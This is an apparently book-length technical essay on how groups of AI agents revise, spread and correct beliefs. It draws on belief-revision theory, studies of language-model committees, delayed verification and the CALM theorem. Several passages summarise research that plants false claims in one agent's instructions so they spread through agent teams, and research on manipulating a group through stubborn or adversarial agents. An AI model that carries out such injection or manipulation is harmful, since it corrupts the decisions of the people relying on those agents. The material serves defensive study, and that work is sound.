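| 1 | bubble sort and quick sort | no binary search; bubble sort and quick sort | if bubble sort, then quick sort |
| 2 onwards | no binary search; bubble sort and quick sort | the same | the same |

At the first step, Alice and Bob disagree about binary search, so Alice drops her opinion on it but accepts his rule about quick sort. Charles does the same. Bob accepts their view because two friends disagree with him. At the second step, everyone's beliefs are consistent with each other, so everyone adopts all of them.

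The students have settled, but how they got there matters if one of them later makes a correction. Alice and Charles both lost their opinion on binary search and got it back from Bob, who had it only from them. If the basis for that opinion fails, none of the three has a record that would show this. This is the circular support described in the section on recording reasons.

Withdrawals generally spread poorly in these games because the agents exchange their current beliefs but not their reasons. Suppose Reader moves from believing P to having no opinion. Having no opinion is consistent with any belief, so under policies 2 to 6 Planner keeps believing P. Under policy 1, Planner drops P if no other neighbour still believes it, and otherwise keeps it.

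Every run of a belief revision game ends in a fixed state or a loop, and the students' run got there in two steps. Three basic claims allow 2³ = 8 possibilities, and each belief is a choice of which of these to leave open, so there are 2⁸ = 256 beliefs that differ in more than wording. Three agents can therefore be in at most 256³ states, about 17 million. A longer run must return to an earlier state, and it repeats from there because the current state fully determines the next one.

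### The price of a guarantee

Policies 5 and 6 settle because an agent that uses them only narrows down its possibilities, and it can't do this forever. For the same reason, the agent can't correct a false belief. If Planner believes P and uses either policy, Reader can send not-P any number of times without effect.

The responsive policies can loop even with three agents. Suppose Planner listens to Reader, Operator listens to Planner, and Reader listens to Operator. Each agent merges its own view with the view of the agent it hears. If one view is P and the other is not-P, the agent ends up with no opinion. If only one of the two agents has an opinion, the merged view is that opinion.

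| Step | Reader | Planner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | not-P | no opinion |
| 1 | P | no opinion | not-P |
| 2 | no opinion | P | not-P |
| 3 | not-P | P | no opinion |
| 4 | not-P | no opinion | P |
| 5 | no opinion | not-P | P |
| 6 | P | not-P | no opinion |

After six steps the group is back at the start, and each agent has believed both P and not-P. Under policy 1 the three views move around the circle and return to where they started after three steps. Merging would have stopped the two-agent swap, because Planner and Operator would both have ended up with no opinion and stayed there, but it doesn't stop the cycling among agents in a circle.

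Policy 3 can even fail on both counts. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, may each have been upgraded. Reader believes that A is upgraded and that B and C are alike. Planner believes that B is upgraded and that A and C are alike. Both can be right only if all three servers are upgraded. Operator believes that none of them is. Suppose Operator merges the three views by distance. "None upgraded" differs by one server from a possibility that Reader accepts (only A) and by one from a possibility that Planner accepts (only B). It matches Operator's own view, so its total is 2. "All upgraded" fits Reader's and Planner's views but differs from Operator's by three servers, for a total of 3. Operator therefore keeps its belief, although both neighbours contradict it and are consistent with each other. If merging counts only whether each agent's belief fits, and not how far off it is, "all upgraded"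 scores best and Operator adopts it.

A group can listen and still settle if its network contains no cycles. Schwind and colleagues prove that such networks always settle under policy 1, and also under policies 2 to 4 if the merging method meets certain conditions, as the distance methods do. Agents that hear nobody never change, so agents that hear only them receive constant input and settle next, and so on down the network. Ruling out cycles is a strict requirement, because two agents that hear each other already form one. If Reader informs Planner, and Planner informs Operator, the group will settle, but Operator's trial call can never reach Planner.

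### When more support for a claim backfires

A group that accepts a claim should presumably still accept it if one member starts out more convinced of it. Schwind and colleagues show that this can fail under all six policies. With policies 5 and 6, three agents are enough. Planner hears Reader, and Operator hears Planner:

- Reader believes that all three servers are upgraded.
- Planner believes that A is upgraded and that B and C are alike, which leaves "all" or "only A".
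- Operator believes that A and C are not upgraded, which leaves "none" or "only B".

Operator picks whichever of its two possibilities is closer to Planner's. "None" differs by one server from "only A", which is one of Planner's possibilities, while "only B" differs from both of Planner's possibilities by two. Operator therefore settles on "none", and Planner, after hearing Reader, settles on "all". Every agent now believes that the three servers are in the same state, but they disagree about which state.

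Suppose Planner had believed from the beginning that the three servers were in the same state. Its starting view would then have been "all". "None" differs from "all" on three servers, while "only B" differs on two, so Operator would settle on "only B" and the group would no longer accept the claim. The added belief rules out "only A", which had led Operator to choose "none".

A follow-up, *Is Promoting Beliefs Useful to Make Them Accepted in Networks of Agents?* (2016), gives an example in which three friends discuss whether two meals at a restaurant are healthy. Alex talks to Beth and Chris, who don't talk to each other. Alex believes that exactly one meal is healthy, Beth that neither is, and Chris that at least one is. With policy 1 and a merging method that minimises the largest disagreement, the friends' beliefs end up alternating between two states, and none of them ever permanently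 accepts that at least one meal is healthy.

The restaurant's manager wants everyone to accept that at least one meal is healthy and can influence only Chris, who already believes it. If Chris instead claims that both meals are healthy, Alex compromises between him and Beth by concluding that exactly one is healthy, and all three friends settle on that after one step. Exaggerating works here when the plain claim failed, which gives agents a bad incentive. The follow-up proves that this problem disappears under any of the six policies if everyone hears everyone and merging picks the possibilities that fit the most agents.

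### What groups of language models do

The theorems assume agents that follow a fixed rule. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into a similar set-up called CoevolveSim. In each run, 48 agents in a network judge a statement about a medicine, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", as correct, incorrect or neither. Then, for ten rounds, all the agents revise simultaneously after reading how many of their neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure in the previous round. The study measured beliefs by the probability a model gave each answer, and made 2,560 runs with 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family.

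When every agent was a copy of one model, giving the copies different roles, such as "chemist" or "mathematician", made them less steady. Their average movement per round roughly doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06 or 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the extra movement cancelled out, as directedness, the net distance an agent travelled divided by the total, fell from 0.97 to a little under 0.5. An agent that takes three equal steps forward and one back scores 0.5. The share of agents holding the most common verdict hardly changed, though it could not rise in the 65% of these runs that began in full agreement. Tracking only the group's verdict would therefore have missed the swings in its members' positions. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether those swings would have died out.

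Using different models had a much larger effect on agreement. With models specialised in fields such as medicine and chemistry, the share of agents holding the most common verdict started at about 70% and rose by 17 to 19 points. Savcisens and colleagues could closely reproduce this share from each agent's current verdict and the proportions of verdicts in the group. Knowing each agent's model and role also helped predict what individual agents would believe at the end. It is thus easier to forecast whether a group will agree than whether Operator in particular has dropped P, and a correction depends on Operator dropping P.

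Agents in CoevolveSim see only the last round. When a committee keeps a transcript, the transcript grows with every message, so the group never returns to an earlier state and the argument that a run must settle or loop no longer applies. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds and choose among three options. On the researchers' own hardware, with all randomness removed, repeated runs were identical. They then gave the agents 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout. The discussions diverged, and the final decision changed on many of the 12 questions. When the agents judged independently and only once, their decisions often depended less on the wording.

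Committees that used commercial models over the internet diverged even when the input was identical and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. Shimao and colleagues measured how fast the average distance between runs grew from round 3 to round 20. On one question, their growth rates imply these increases:

| | No roles | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
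| Different models | 5 times | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles and mixing models each increased the divergence, but combining them caused less divergence than mixing models alone. Cutting the number of earlier arguments that agents could see from 15 to 3 slowed the divergence on all four questions tested. This suggests that the divergence comes partly from agents rereading old arguments, and that longer discussions aren't safer.

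A follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), traced the drift to single words. A model writes by choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of scored candidates, and sometimes the top two are nearly tied. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai replayed a five-agent discussion exactly, then nudged the model's internal state at chosen points. At near-ties, 604 of 5,120 nudges (11.8%) changed the text within the next ten tokens. None of the 2,560 nudges did so where the top candidate was far ahead. They then let the discussion continue from 15 of the changed texts. All 15 discussions remained different in wording, four led to changed preferences or decisions, and three ended in a different final decision.

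Shimao and Khern-am-nuai chose these 15 cases because the text had already changed, so three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often committees go astray, but it does show that one word can be enough to cause it. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might have fewer near-ties. Even so, getting the same result when replaying a run doesn't show what would have happened if Reader had phrased its withdrawal slightly differently.

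### Speaking order, loops and round limits

Taking turns stops the two-agent swap but doesn't guarantee that a larger group settles. In the three-agent circle, suppose each agent copies the one it hears, and they speak in the order Reader, Planner, Operator. Reader copies Operator's view and Planner copies Reader's, so the group settles after one round. In the opposite order, Operator copies not-P from Planner, Planner copies P from Reader, and Reader copies not-P from Operator. All three views then reverse in every later round. Agents should therefore speak in the direction in which the messages travel, beginning with the agent that has the evidence. It is also worth rerunning the exchange in another order, because a different answer would show that the result depends on the order.

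To detect loops, a program can store, after every round, a fingerprint made from each agent's beliefs, the messages still in transit and whose turn is next. The group has settled if the fingerprint matches the previous round's, and is looping if it matches an older one. Comparing only what the agents announce isn't enough, since two agents can repeat the same estimates for several rounds and then change them.

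With language models the full text never repeats, so the program has to compare each agent's verdicts on a few key claims, such as P, D (the billing job can move) and S (shut down the version-1 link). A match with an earlier round no longer proves that the group has settled or will loop, because the models may answer differently next time. Three or four reversals on the same claim are still a good reason to stop the discussion.

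A round limit ends any run that loop detection misses, and for some groups a builder can calculate it. In *Conciliation and Consensus in Iterated Belief Merging*, Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis study agents that repeatedly merge everyone's beliefs and then revise. If the agents give priority to their own beliefs, the number of rounds is at most the total number of their open possibilities minus the number of agents, because each agent must keep at least one. In one example, three agents have 3, 3 and 4 possibilities open, so the limit is 10 − 3 = 7 rounds, and the agents stopped changing after two. But such agents end with a possibility they all accept only if they started with one.

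For agents that give priority to the group's view, Gauwin and colleagues only conjecture that the process always settles. It settled in all their tests, within five rounds for up to three basic claims and within ten for four. A builder without a proof can set the round limit by running the system many times and allowing somewhat more rounds than the slowest run needed. In the billing group, a withdrawal takes two rounds to get from Reader to Operator and a third to confirm that nothing else changes, so a limit of five or six leaves some room.

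Origin labels make it much easier to guarantee that revision settles. If agents exchange labelled observations and compute their conclusions from them, each entry on an agent's list can change at most twice, from absent to present and from present to withdrawn. With five observations and three agents, there can be at most 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 changes, whatever order the agents speak in. This limit holds only if withdrawn entries stay on the list and a reinstated observation gets a new label. Once the lists stop changing, the conclusions also stop changing, unless the agents' rules contradict each other, as with the shutdown that created its own archive job.

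When a group does reach the limit, the builder needs a rule for what happens next:

- Don't use the answer from the last round. In the two-agent swap, a limit of ten rounds leaves Planner believing P, and a limit of eleven leaves it believing not-P.
- Keep the claims that held in every state of the loop, and mark the others as undecided. The three friends at the restaurant never settled on how many meals were healthy, but throughout their loop they all believed that at most one was.
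- Suspend irreversible plans that rest on an undecided claim. If D is undecided, Operator leaves the version-1 link running.
- Get new evidence from outside the group. One more round can't tell Planner and Operator which of them is right about P, but a trial call to the live service can.

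## Correcting an error that has already spread

Suppose Reader withdraws P, the claim that the service accepts version 2, a week after announcing it. By then Planner has calculated how much money the migration will save, Operator has booked a maintenance window, and a summary for managers lists the migration as on schedule. All three depend on P without mentioning it, so a search for "version 2" would miss them. Few language-model agents record the reasons that would link them to P.

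### How an error changes form

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a short narrative, and a reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

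Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors immediately after the first stage, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then looked for the errors in each agent's text using both GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, and a program that compared numbers with reference figures.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
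| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final version, 82 of the errors (23.7%) were not found by either checker. Some of these had probably dropped out of the text. In another run of the pipeline, with no checks, about 39% of the planted errors had disappeared by the end.

In the paper, an error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. To measure how likely an error is to go unnoticed between states, Singh and Pawar put a gate at each handover. Each gate is a program that compares the numbers with reference values and reports any it rejects to the next agent. Errors escaped the first gate 24.6% of the time, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%.

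The 89.3% figure greatly overstates how hard errors are to catch once they are part of a narrative. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text at the third handover, and the gate there caught 10.7% of the original total, or about 43% of what was left. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second, so errors do become harder to catch. Multiplying the three escape rates predicts that 10.6% of errors get past every gate, but 23.1% did, so an error that one gate misses is likely to get past the next one too.

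Singh and Pawar then compared gates at every handover with a single check at the end:

| | No checks | Check at the end | Gate at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

They conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. But the check at the end could only flag errors, because no later agent could fix them. The comparison therefore shows that a warning is useless if nobody acts on it, and leaves open how well a late repair would work. A fairer test would have sent the flagged report back to the writer.

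The first gate alone caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so a builder who can use only one gate should put it first, where the figures are still plain numbers. That gate still needs reference values. Without them, the best of five language models caught 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's text, and wrong dollar amounts were the hardest to spot because most were plausible.

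The gates reduced the reports' score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a report built on a false number can be consistent.

### Small errors that become agreement

Agents in a chain each hear an error once, but agents that talk back and forth hear it repeatedly and from several others. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer or tester.

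Their model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ of having adopted the false claim. In each round, every agent j that i hears has one chance to pass it on:

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ)]

β is the chance that a neighbour who holds the claim passes it on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it by itself in that round. In teams where everyone hears everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, three neighbours who hold the claim would have a 75% chance of convincing an agent in one round. If nobody repeated the claim, half of the agents holding it would still hold it 27 rounds later. For other arrangements, the fitted δ was between 0 and 0.02, so a builder can't count on agents to forget an error.

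Xie and colleagues predict that a small error will grow if βρ > δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone hears everyone, ρ is the number of other agents, and three agents easily exceed the limit (βρ = 0.74, δ = 0.025). The test is unreliable for a strictly one-way chain, because ρ is zero and the test predicts no growth, but the error can still pass from each agent to the next.

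One experiment measured the effect of delay by intervening at different steps of a workflow and counting the rounds of text the error had already affected. The count was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. It measures how much there was to clean up, which naturally grows with time, but not whether agents were less willing to accept the correction.

Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. It keeps a graph of where each claim came from and which claims support or contradict it, and compares new claims with those it has already confirmed:

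- If a claim follows from confirmed ones, the program passes it on and marks it as confirmed.
- If it contradicts a confirmed claim, the program returns the message to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- If it does neither, the program treats it as uncertain. It can tag the claim and pass it on, or look for outside evidence first.

The table averages results from three frameworks under three kinds of attack. In two of the attacks, the planted claim came with a false justification, such as "per company policy".

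| Safeguard | Results free of the planted error | Results both usable and free of it | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Program tags uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Program also verifies uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Program verifies all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Full verification cost almost three times as much as tagging and gained five percentage points. Two existing safeguards kept the error out of 79% and 76% of results, but only 11% and 16% were both free of the error and usable, because the safeguards often stopped the work instead of repairing it.

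Xie and colleagues also tested the program with its blocking switched off. It still found false claims, but only 3.1% of results were free of the error, about the same as the 2.2% without any safeguard.

The attacks all began at the start of the work, so the results show how to stop an error from spreading but not how to remove one that a group has already accepted. The design could even make removal harder. If the program had confirmed P before Reader noticed the test server, it would treat not-P as a contradiction and return it to Reader for rewriting. Operator's settings would need a way to mark P as unconfirmed first. The graph is still useful for cleaning up, because the program can rebuild it from old logs and a builder could then trace what depends on P.

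### Noticing an error and fixing it

An agent that notices something wrong with its input must still produce a right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured the two steps separately. Five models answered mathematics and science questions, either in five-round debates among three agents or by reviewing their own answers once. The study counted every changed answer as noticing, so the count includes changes made at random.

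How often models changed an answer depended heavily on the model and the question. In debates the rate ranged from 1.3% to 21%, and GPT-4.1 changed its answers several times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. The share of changed answers that were wrong varied much less, from 53% to 94% across all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method.

Changing to a wrong answer lowers accuracy only when the original answer was right. In debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes led to a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of changes replaced a right answer, but their own figures imply many more in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions without new information, it made 126 changes, of which about 43 led to the right answer. Its accuracy still fell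 by two percentage points, or about 12 answers, so it must have lost about 55 right answers, a few of them perhaps because the grading program couldn't read the new answer.

So a correction should say what is now true, if the sender knows. For example, "the filing says $63.1 billion" is better than "there is a problem with the cost figure", which leaves the next agent to guess the number. A withdrawal is easier to follow in one respect, because Operator can treat P as open. The questions in this study each had one right answer, so the high failure rates may not carry over to withdrawals.

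### When the correction itself is out of date

A verifier is an agent or program that checks claims against a source outside the conversation. Checking takes time, so the verifier may correct for an error that the agents have already reduced. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows that, in a model where beliefs are numbers, such corrections can make the group's beliefs swing back and forth.

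Suppose Operator's estimate of how long the billing job takes is ten minutes too high. Each round, a verifier tells it to change the estimate by a fraction k of the error that the verifier saw two rounds earlier. The error then follows the rule

next error = current error − k × error two rounds back

If the error had been ten minutes for some time, it develops like this (in minutes):

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
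|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −5 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| k = 0.7 | 10 | 3 | −4 | −11 | −13.1 | −10.3 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 11.0 |

With k = 0.5, Operator has the right estimate after two rounds, but the verifier is still reacting to the original ten-minute error and tells Operator to take off another five minutes. The estimate keeps overshooting the correct value, but by less each time, first by 7.5 minutes, then 5.6, then 4.1. With k = 0.7, the overshoots grow from 13.1 to 15.6 to 18.2 minutes and keep growing.

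The boundary is k ≈ 0.618, where the swings neither grow nor shrink. We can check this by supposing that the error in round t is cos(36° × t), which repeats every ten rounds. By standard trigonometric identities, the change from round t to round t + 1 is −2 sin 18° times the error in round t − 2. This is Operator's rule with k = 2 sin 18°, or about 0.618. To avoid overshooting at all, k must be at most 4/27, or about 0.15.

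For a delay of d rounds, the boundary is 2 sin(180°/(4d + 2)):

| Delay in rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe k (must stay below) | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.285 |

Itkin's full model has many agents. In each round, every agent moves its belief towards those of its neighbours and also receives a delayed correction. Some agents always hold the true value, because they have access to verified evidence. The model also allows faulty agents that keep pushing others away from the truth. Itkin proves that the network's behaviour separates into independent patterns, each of which follows a rule like Operator's:

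next error = a × current error − k × error d rounds back

The faster averaging alone would remove that pattern of error, the smaller a is. As long as agents don't move too far towards their neighbours in one step, a lies between 0 and 1, and the pattern that averaging removes most slowly sets the limit on k for the whole group. With a delay of two rounds, this limit is about 0.78 if a = 0.5 and falls towards 0.618 as a approaches 1. Adding agents that hold the true value never lowers the limit. If messages between ordinary agents also take two rounds to arrive, the combined strength of averaging and correction must stay below 0.618.

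Weak corrections have a drawback too, since they leave a larger error when the fault persists. If a faulty agent keeps adding one minute per round to Operator's estimate, the estimate settles 1/k minutes too high, which is two minutes with k = 0.5 and ten minutes with k = 0.1.

Itkin tested the swings on six open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, using eight questions with numerical answers. He used a program to calculate the delayed correction with k = 0.5 and instructed the agents in the prompt to follow it. The table shows how many of the 24 runs per model swung clearly above and below the true value.

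| Model | No delay | Delay of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

Estimates also varied significantly more over time with the delay in five of the six models, all but Mistral-Nemo. Since the program imposed the rule, this shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction faithfully enough for the estimates to swing, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows the same rule.

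Itkin shows that errors on factual questions can rise and fall repeatedly if something keeps pushing agents towards the error, even though an answer can't overshoot the truth. In one example, the amount of error cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. A larger test in September 2026 compared immediate fact-checking with a delay of five rounds, using 400 factual questions and three agents facing four others that always repeated wrong answers. The agents often declined to answer, which left it unclear whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less. The share of right answers hardly differed, at 59.8% without delay and 61.2% with it on one benchmark, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other.

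A builder can avoid much of the problem by wording corrections to state the correct value instead of an adjustment. "Take five minutes off" is wrong if Operator has already adjusted its estimate by the time the message arrives, but "The job takes 50 minutes" stays right as long as the job's running time doesn't change. If Operator then moves halfway from its current estimate to 50 in each round, its error falls from 10 minutes to 5 to 2.5 and never changes sign, however old the measurement is.

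### Which agents to correct first

When there are too few verifiers for every agent, the builder must choose where to put them. Itkin scores a placement by how far random disturbances would push the agents' beliefs from the truth. The score is the sum of the diagonal entries of the inverse of a matrix M. Each diagonal entry of M is the agent's number of links plus the strength of general correction, plus w if the agent has its own verifier. Each off-diagonal entry is −1 if the two agents are linked and 0 otherwise.

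In the chain from Reader to Planner to Operator, if messages are treated as two-way, with a general strength of 0.5 and w = 2, the score is 2.95 without a verifier. A verifier on Planner lowers it to 1.93, and one on Reader or Operator lowers it to 1.94, so where the verifier goes hardly matters in such a small group.

For larger groups, the greedy rule assigns the first verifier to the agent where it lowers the score most, recalculates, and repeats until no verifiers are left. Itkin tested it on three groups of five agents, with a single link between neighbouring groups and eight verifiers to place. The score fell from 9.1 to 2.3 with the greedy rule, 2.5 with random placement and 2.9 when the verifiers went to the agents with the most links. The greedy rule put its first three verifiers in three different groups because a verifier also helps its neighbours, so a second one nearby adds less.

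Because of these diminishing returns, each greedy choice closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to the best possible placement of m verifiers. Two greedily placed verifiers therefore achieve at least 75% of the best possible reduction, and any number achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The guarantee covers only this score. In Itkin's six-agent network, the placement with the better score leaves larger errors, on average, when faulty agents push steadily in one direction. Nobody has tested the greedy rule with language models.

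Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied influential positions in groups of language models and found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology closely matches how these groups' opinions develop. In this model, an agent's new belief in each round is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The weight on the initial belief is called stubbornness. Since every belief is an average of earlier ones, the group can't overshoot as it does in Itkin's model, but it may settle without agreeing.

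One agent that missed a correction can undo much of it. Suppose Planner coordinates five other agents, which hear only Planner, while Planner hears all five equally. Everyone has accepted that D, "the billing job can move", is unsupported and gives it a probability of 0, except one agent that never received the message and stays at 1. If the others put a weight of 0.2 on their initial belief and 0.8 on what they hear, the group settles as follows:

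| Agent that missed the correction | Planner | Each of the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Planner | 1 | 0.80 |

If the others weren't stubborn at all, every agent would eventually return to 1 in both cases. Abedini and colleagues prove that a single agent can dominate a group if it is stubborn and influential enough.

Experiments by Xie and colleagues support correcting the coordinator first. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while an error planted in another agent reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A verifier should therefore check what the coordinator sends out before it checks the other agents. It also has to find any agent that missed the correction.

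Abedini and colleagues find that a group is harder to manipulate if it has more honest agents, if its agents are more stubborn, or if they trust suspicious neighbours less. Adding honest agents takes a lot of resources, and stubborn agents resist corrections as well as attacks. If an agent starts out certain of D and gives that initial belief a weight of 0.2, its confidence in D never falls below 0.2, even if all its neighbours have dropped D.

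They therefore recommend the third, with trust that adjusts during the discussion, and report that it defends groups even against attackers that adapt to it. Agents should trust another agent less when its evidence fails a check, not merely because it disagrees. A rule based on disagreement could block Reader's withdrawal, as could a filter that admits only similar views.

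## Keeping shared memory and plans up to date

An agent that accepts corrections can still end up holding a withdrawn belief if messages arrive out of order. Suppose Reader sends Operator the claim P, "the payment service accepts version 2", but a network fault delays the message. An hour later Reader withdraws P, and this message gets through at once. Operator does not yet believe P, so it does nothing. Then the delayed announcement arrives, and Operator accepts P as news. The network delivered every message, yet Operator now holds a belief that Reader has withdrawn.

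### When the withdrawal arrives first

One remedy is to give each claim version numbers, separate from those of the payment interface. Reader marks its announcement of P as number 10 and the withdrawal as number 11. Operator remembers the highest number it has seen for P and ignores anything lower, so it discards the late announcement. This works only if Operator stored the 11 when the withdrawal arrived, even though it had nothing to remove then. A single agent must also issue all the numbers for a given claim. If Reader and Planner could both change P, each might send a number 11 with different content, and Operator couldn't tell which to believe. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) applies version stamps to fixes that agents have saved for errors in outside services, so that an agent can drop a fix that no longer works after the data on the server changes.

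Operator can also keep a record of the withdrawal, as it does for withdrawn observations, and check each new announcement against it. This needs a unique label for each announcement but no shared counter, so any number of agents can make announcements. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the same technique for online shopping carts. The servers keep one set of items the customer has added and another of items the customer has deleted, and both sets only grow. The cart contains whatever is in the "added" set but not in the "deleted" set, so the order in which a server receives the messages doesn't matter.

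The third remedy is causal delivery. Every message lists the earlier messages it follows from, and the receiving software holds it back until those have arrived. Reader's withdrawal lists the announcement, so Operator's software holds the withdrawal until the announcement arrives, then delivers both in order. Operator briefly believes P, then drops it. Hellerstein and Alvaro use a similar rule for the checkout. The checkout message lists all the customer's earlier changes, and a server doesn't process the order until it has them all.

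However, holding back corrections is risky. If the announcement never arrives, the withdrawal is held forever, and Operator may meanwhile have read P in someone's notes. A withdrawal should therefore take effect as soon as it arrives, which the kept record makes possible.

None of the three remedies covers a related case. Suppose Operator has received both of Reader's messages, but Planner hasn't heard about the withdrawal. Planner sends Operator D, "the billing job can move". Nobody has withdrawn D, no newer version exists, and Operator already has every message that D follows from. Operator therefore accepts D, although Reader has withdrawn P, its only basis. To detect this, Operator needs to know which version of P Planner used.

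### Why "what do we believe now?" is the hard question

The two sets for the shopping cart work because they never shrink. Hellerstein and Alvaro explain how this property determines which problems a group of machines can solve without coordination, meaning without waiting for each other to agree or to confirm that nothing more is coming. They call a program monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output. If F is the program and A and B are sets of input, then

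if A ⊆ B, then F(A) ⊆ F(B)

Ameloot and colleagues proved the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), which states that a program can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. An implementation is consistent if its outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate this with two similar-looking tasks. The first is detecting deadlock in a database, where transactions wait for each other in a loop. Each machine has only part of the record of which transactions are waiting for which, so the machines share their parts. Once a machine finds a loop, it can declare a deadlock immediately, because no further information can remove the loop. The second task is deleting objects in memory that a program can no longer reach. A machine that has found no path to an object can't safely delete it until it has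 heard from all the other machines, since any of them may have a record of one. This is true even if the machine already holds all the data, because it has no way to determine that it does.

A log of announcements and withdrawals behaves like the deadlock task. Agents can merge their logs in any order, and once they have received the same messages, they have the same log. But the question "what do we believe now?" behaves like the deletion task, because the answer is everything announced minus everything withdrawn:

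| Operator's log | What Operator believes |
|---|---|
| announcement 1 (P) | P |
| announcement 1 (P), withdrawal of announcement 1 | nothing about P |

The log has grown, but the set of beliefs has shrunk. Operator can be sure that it will eventually agree with any agent that receives the same messages and applies the same rules, but it can't tell from its own log whether a withdrawal is on its way.

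Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to a shared notebook that language-model agents use to plan trips. The agents can only add notes, so they need no locks. If they could edit each other's notes, they would need some way to keep the copies consistent. The billing agents could also use such a notebook, and Reader could add "I withdraw P" without locking anything. But when Operator decides whether to act on P, it must treat the notebook as complete, so the consistency problem returns.

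*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the CALM theorem from one family of database programs to any function whose inputs and outputs have an order, and explains what coordination has to achieve. Suppose three voters are choosing between two candidates, a and b. After two votes for a, the system can announce the winner, because the third vote can't change the result. If a and b have one vote each, it can report "no majority so far". But to declare that there is no winner, it must first close the polls so that the third vote can't be cast. Hellerstein calls an irrevocable decision like this a commitment. Locks and voting protocols are ways to enforce commitments.

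So Operator can safely make some statements about P but not others. "P stood when I had read up to Reader's message 10" will still be true after message 11, so Operator can write it in a report without asking anyone. Shutting down the version-1 link, however, treats P as settled when a message that could overturn it may still be outstanding.

### Which tasks need coordination

Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, applies the CALM theorem to ordinary work, using a classification by the organisation theorist Thompson. In pooled work, people contribute separately to a common result. In sequential work, each person hands a result to the next. In reciprocal work, they adjust to each other. Ju proves that pooled tasks are monotonic, and that sequential tasks are monotonic if messages arrive in causal order. Reciprocal tasks are monotonic if agents only add to each other's results, but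 not if they retract or restrict earlier ones. Changing "at least 5" to "at least 6" counts as an addition, because the earlier statement remains true.

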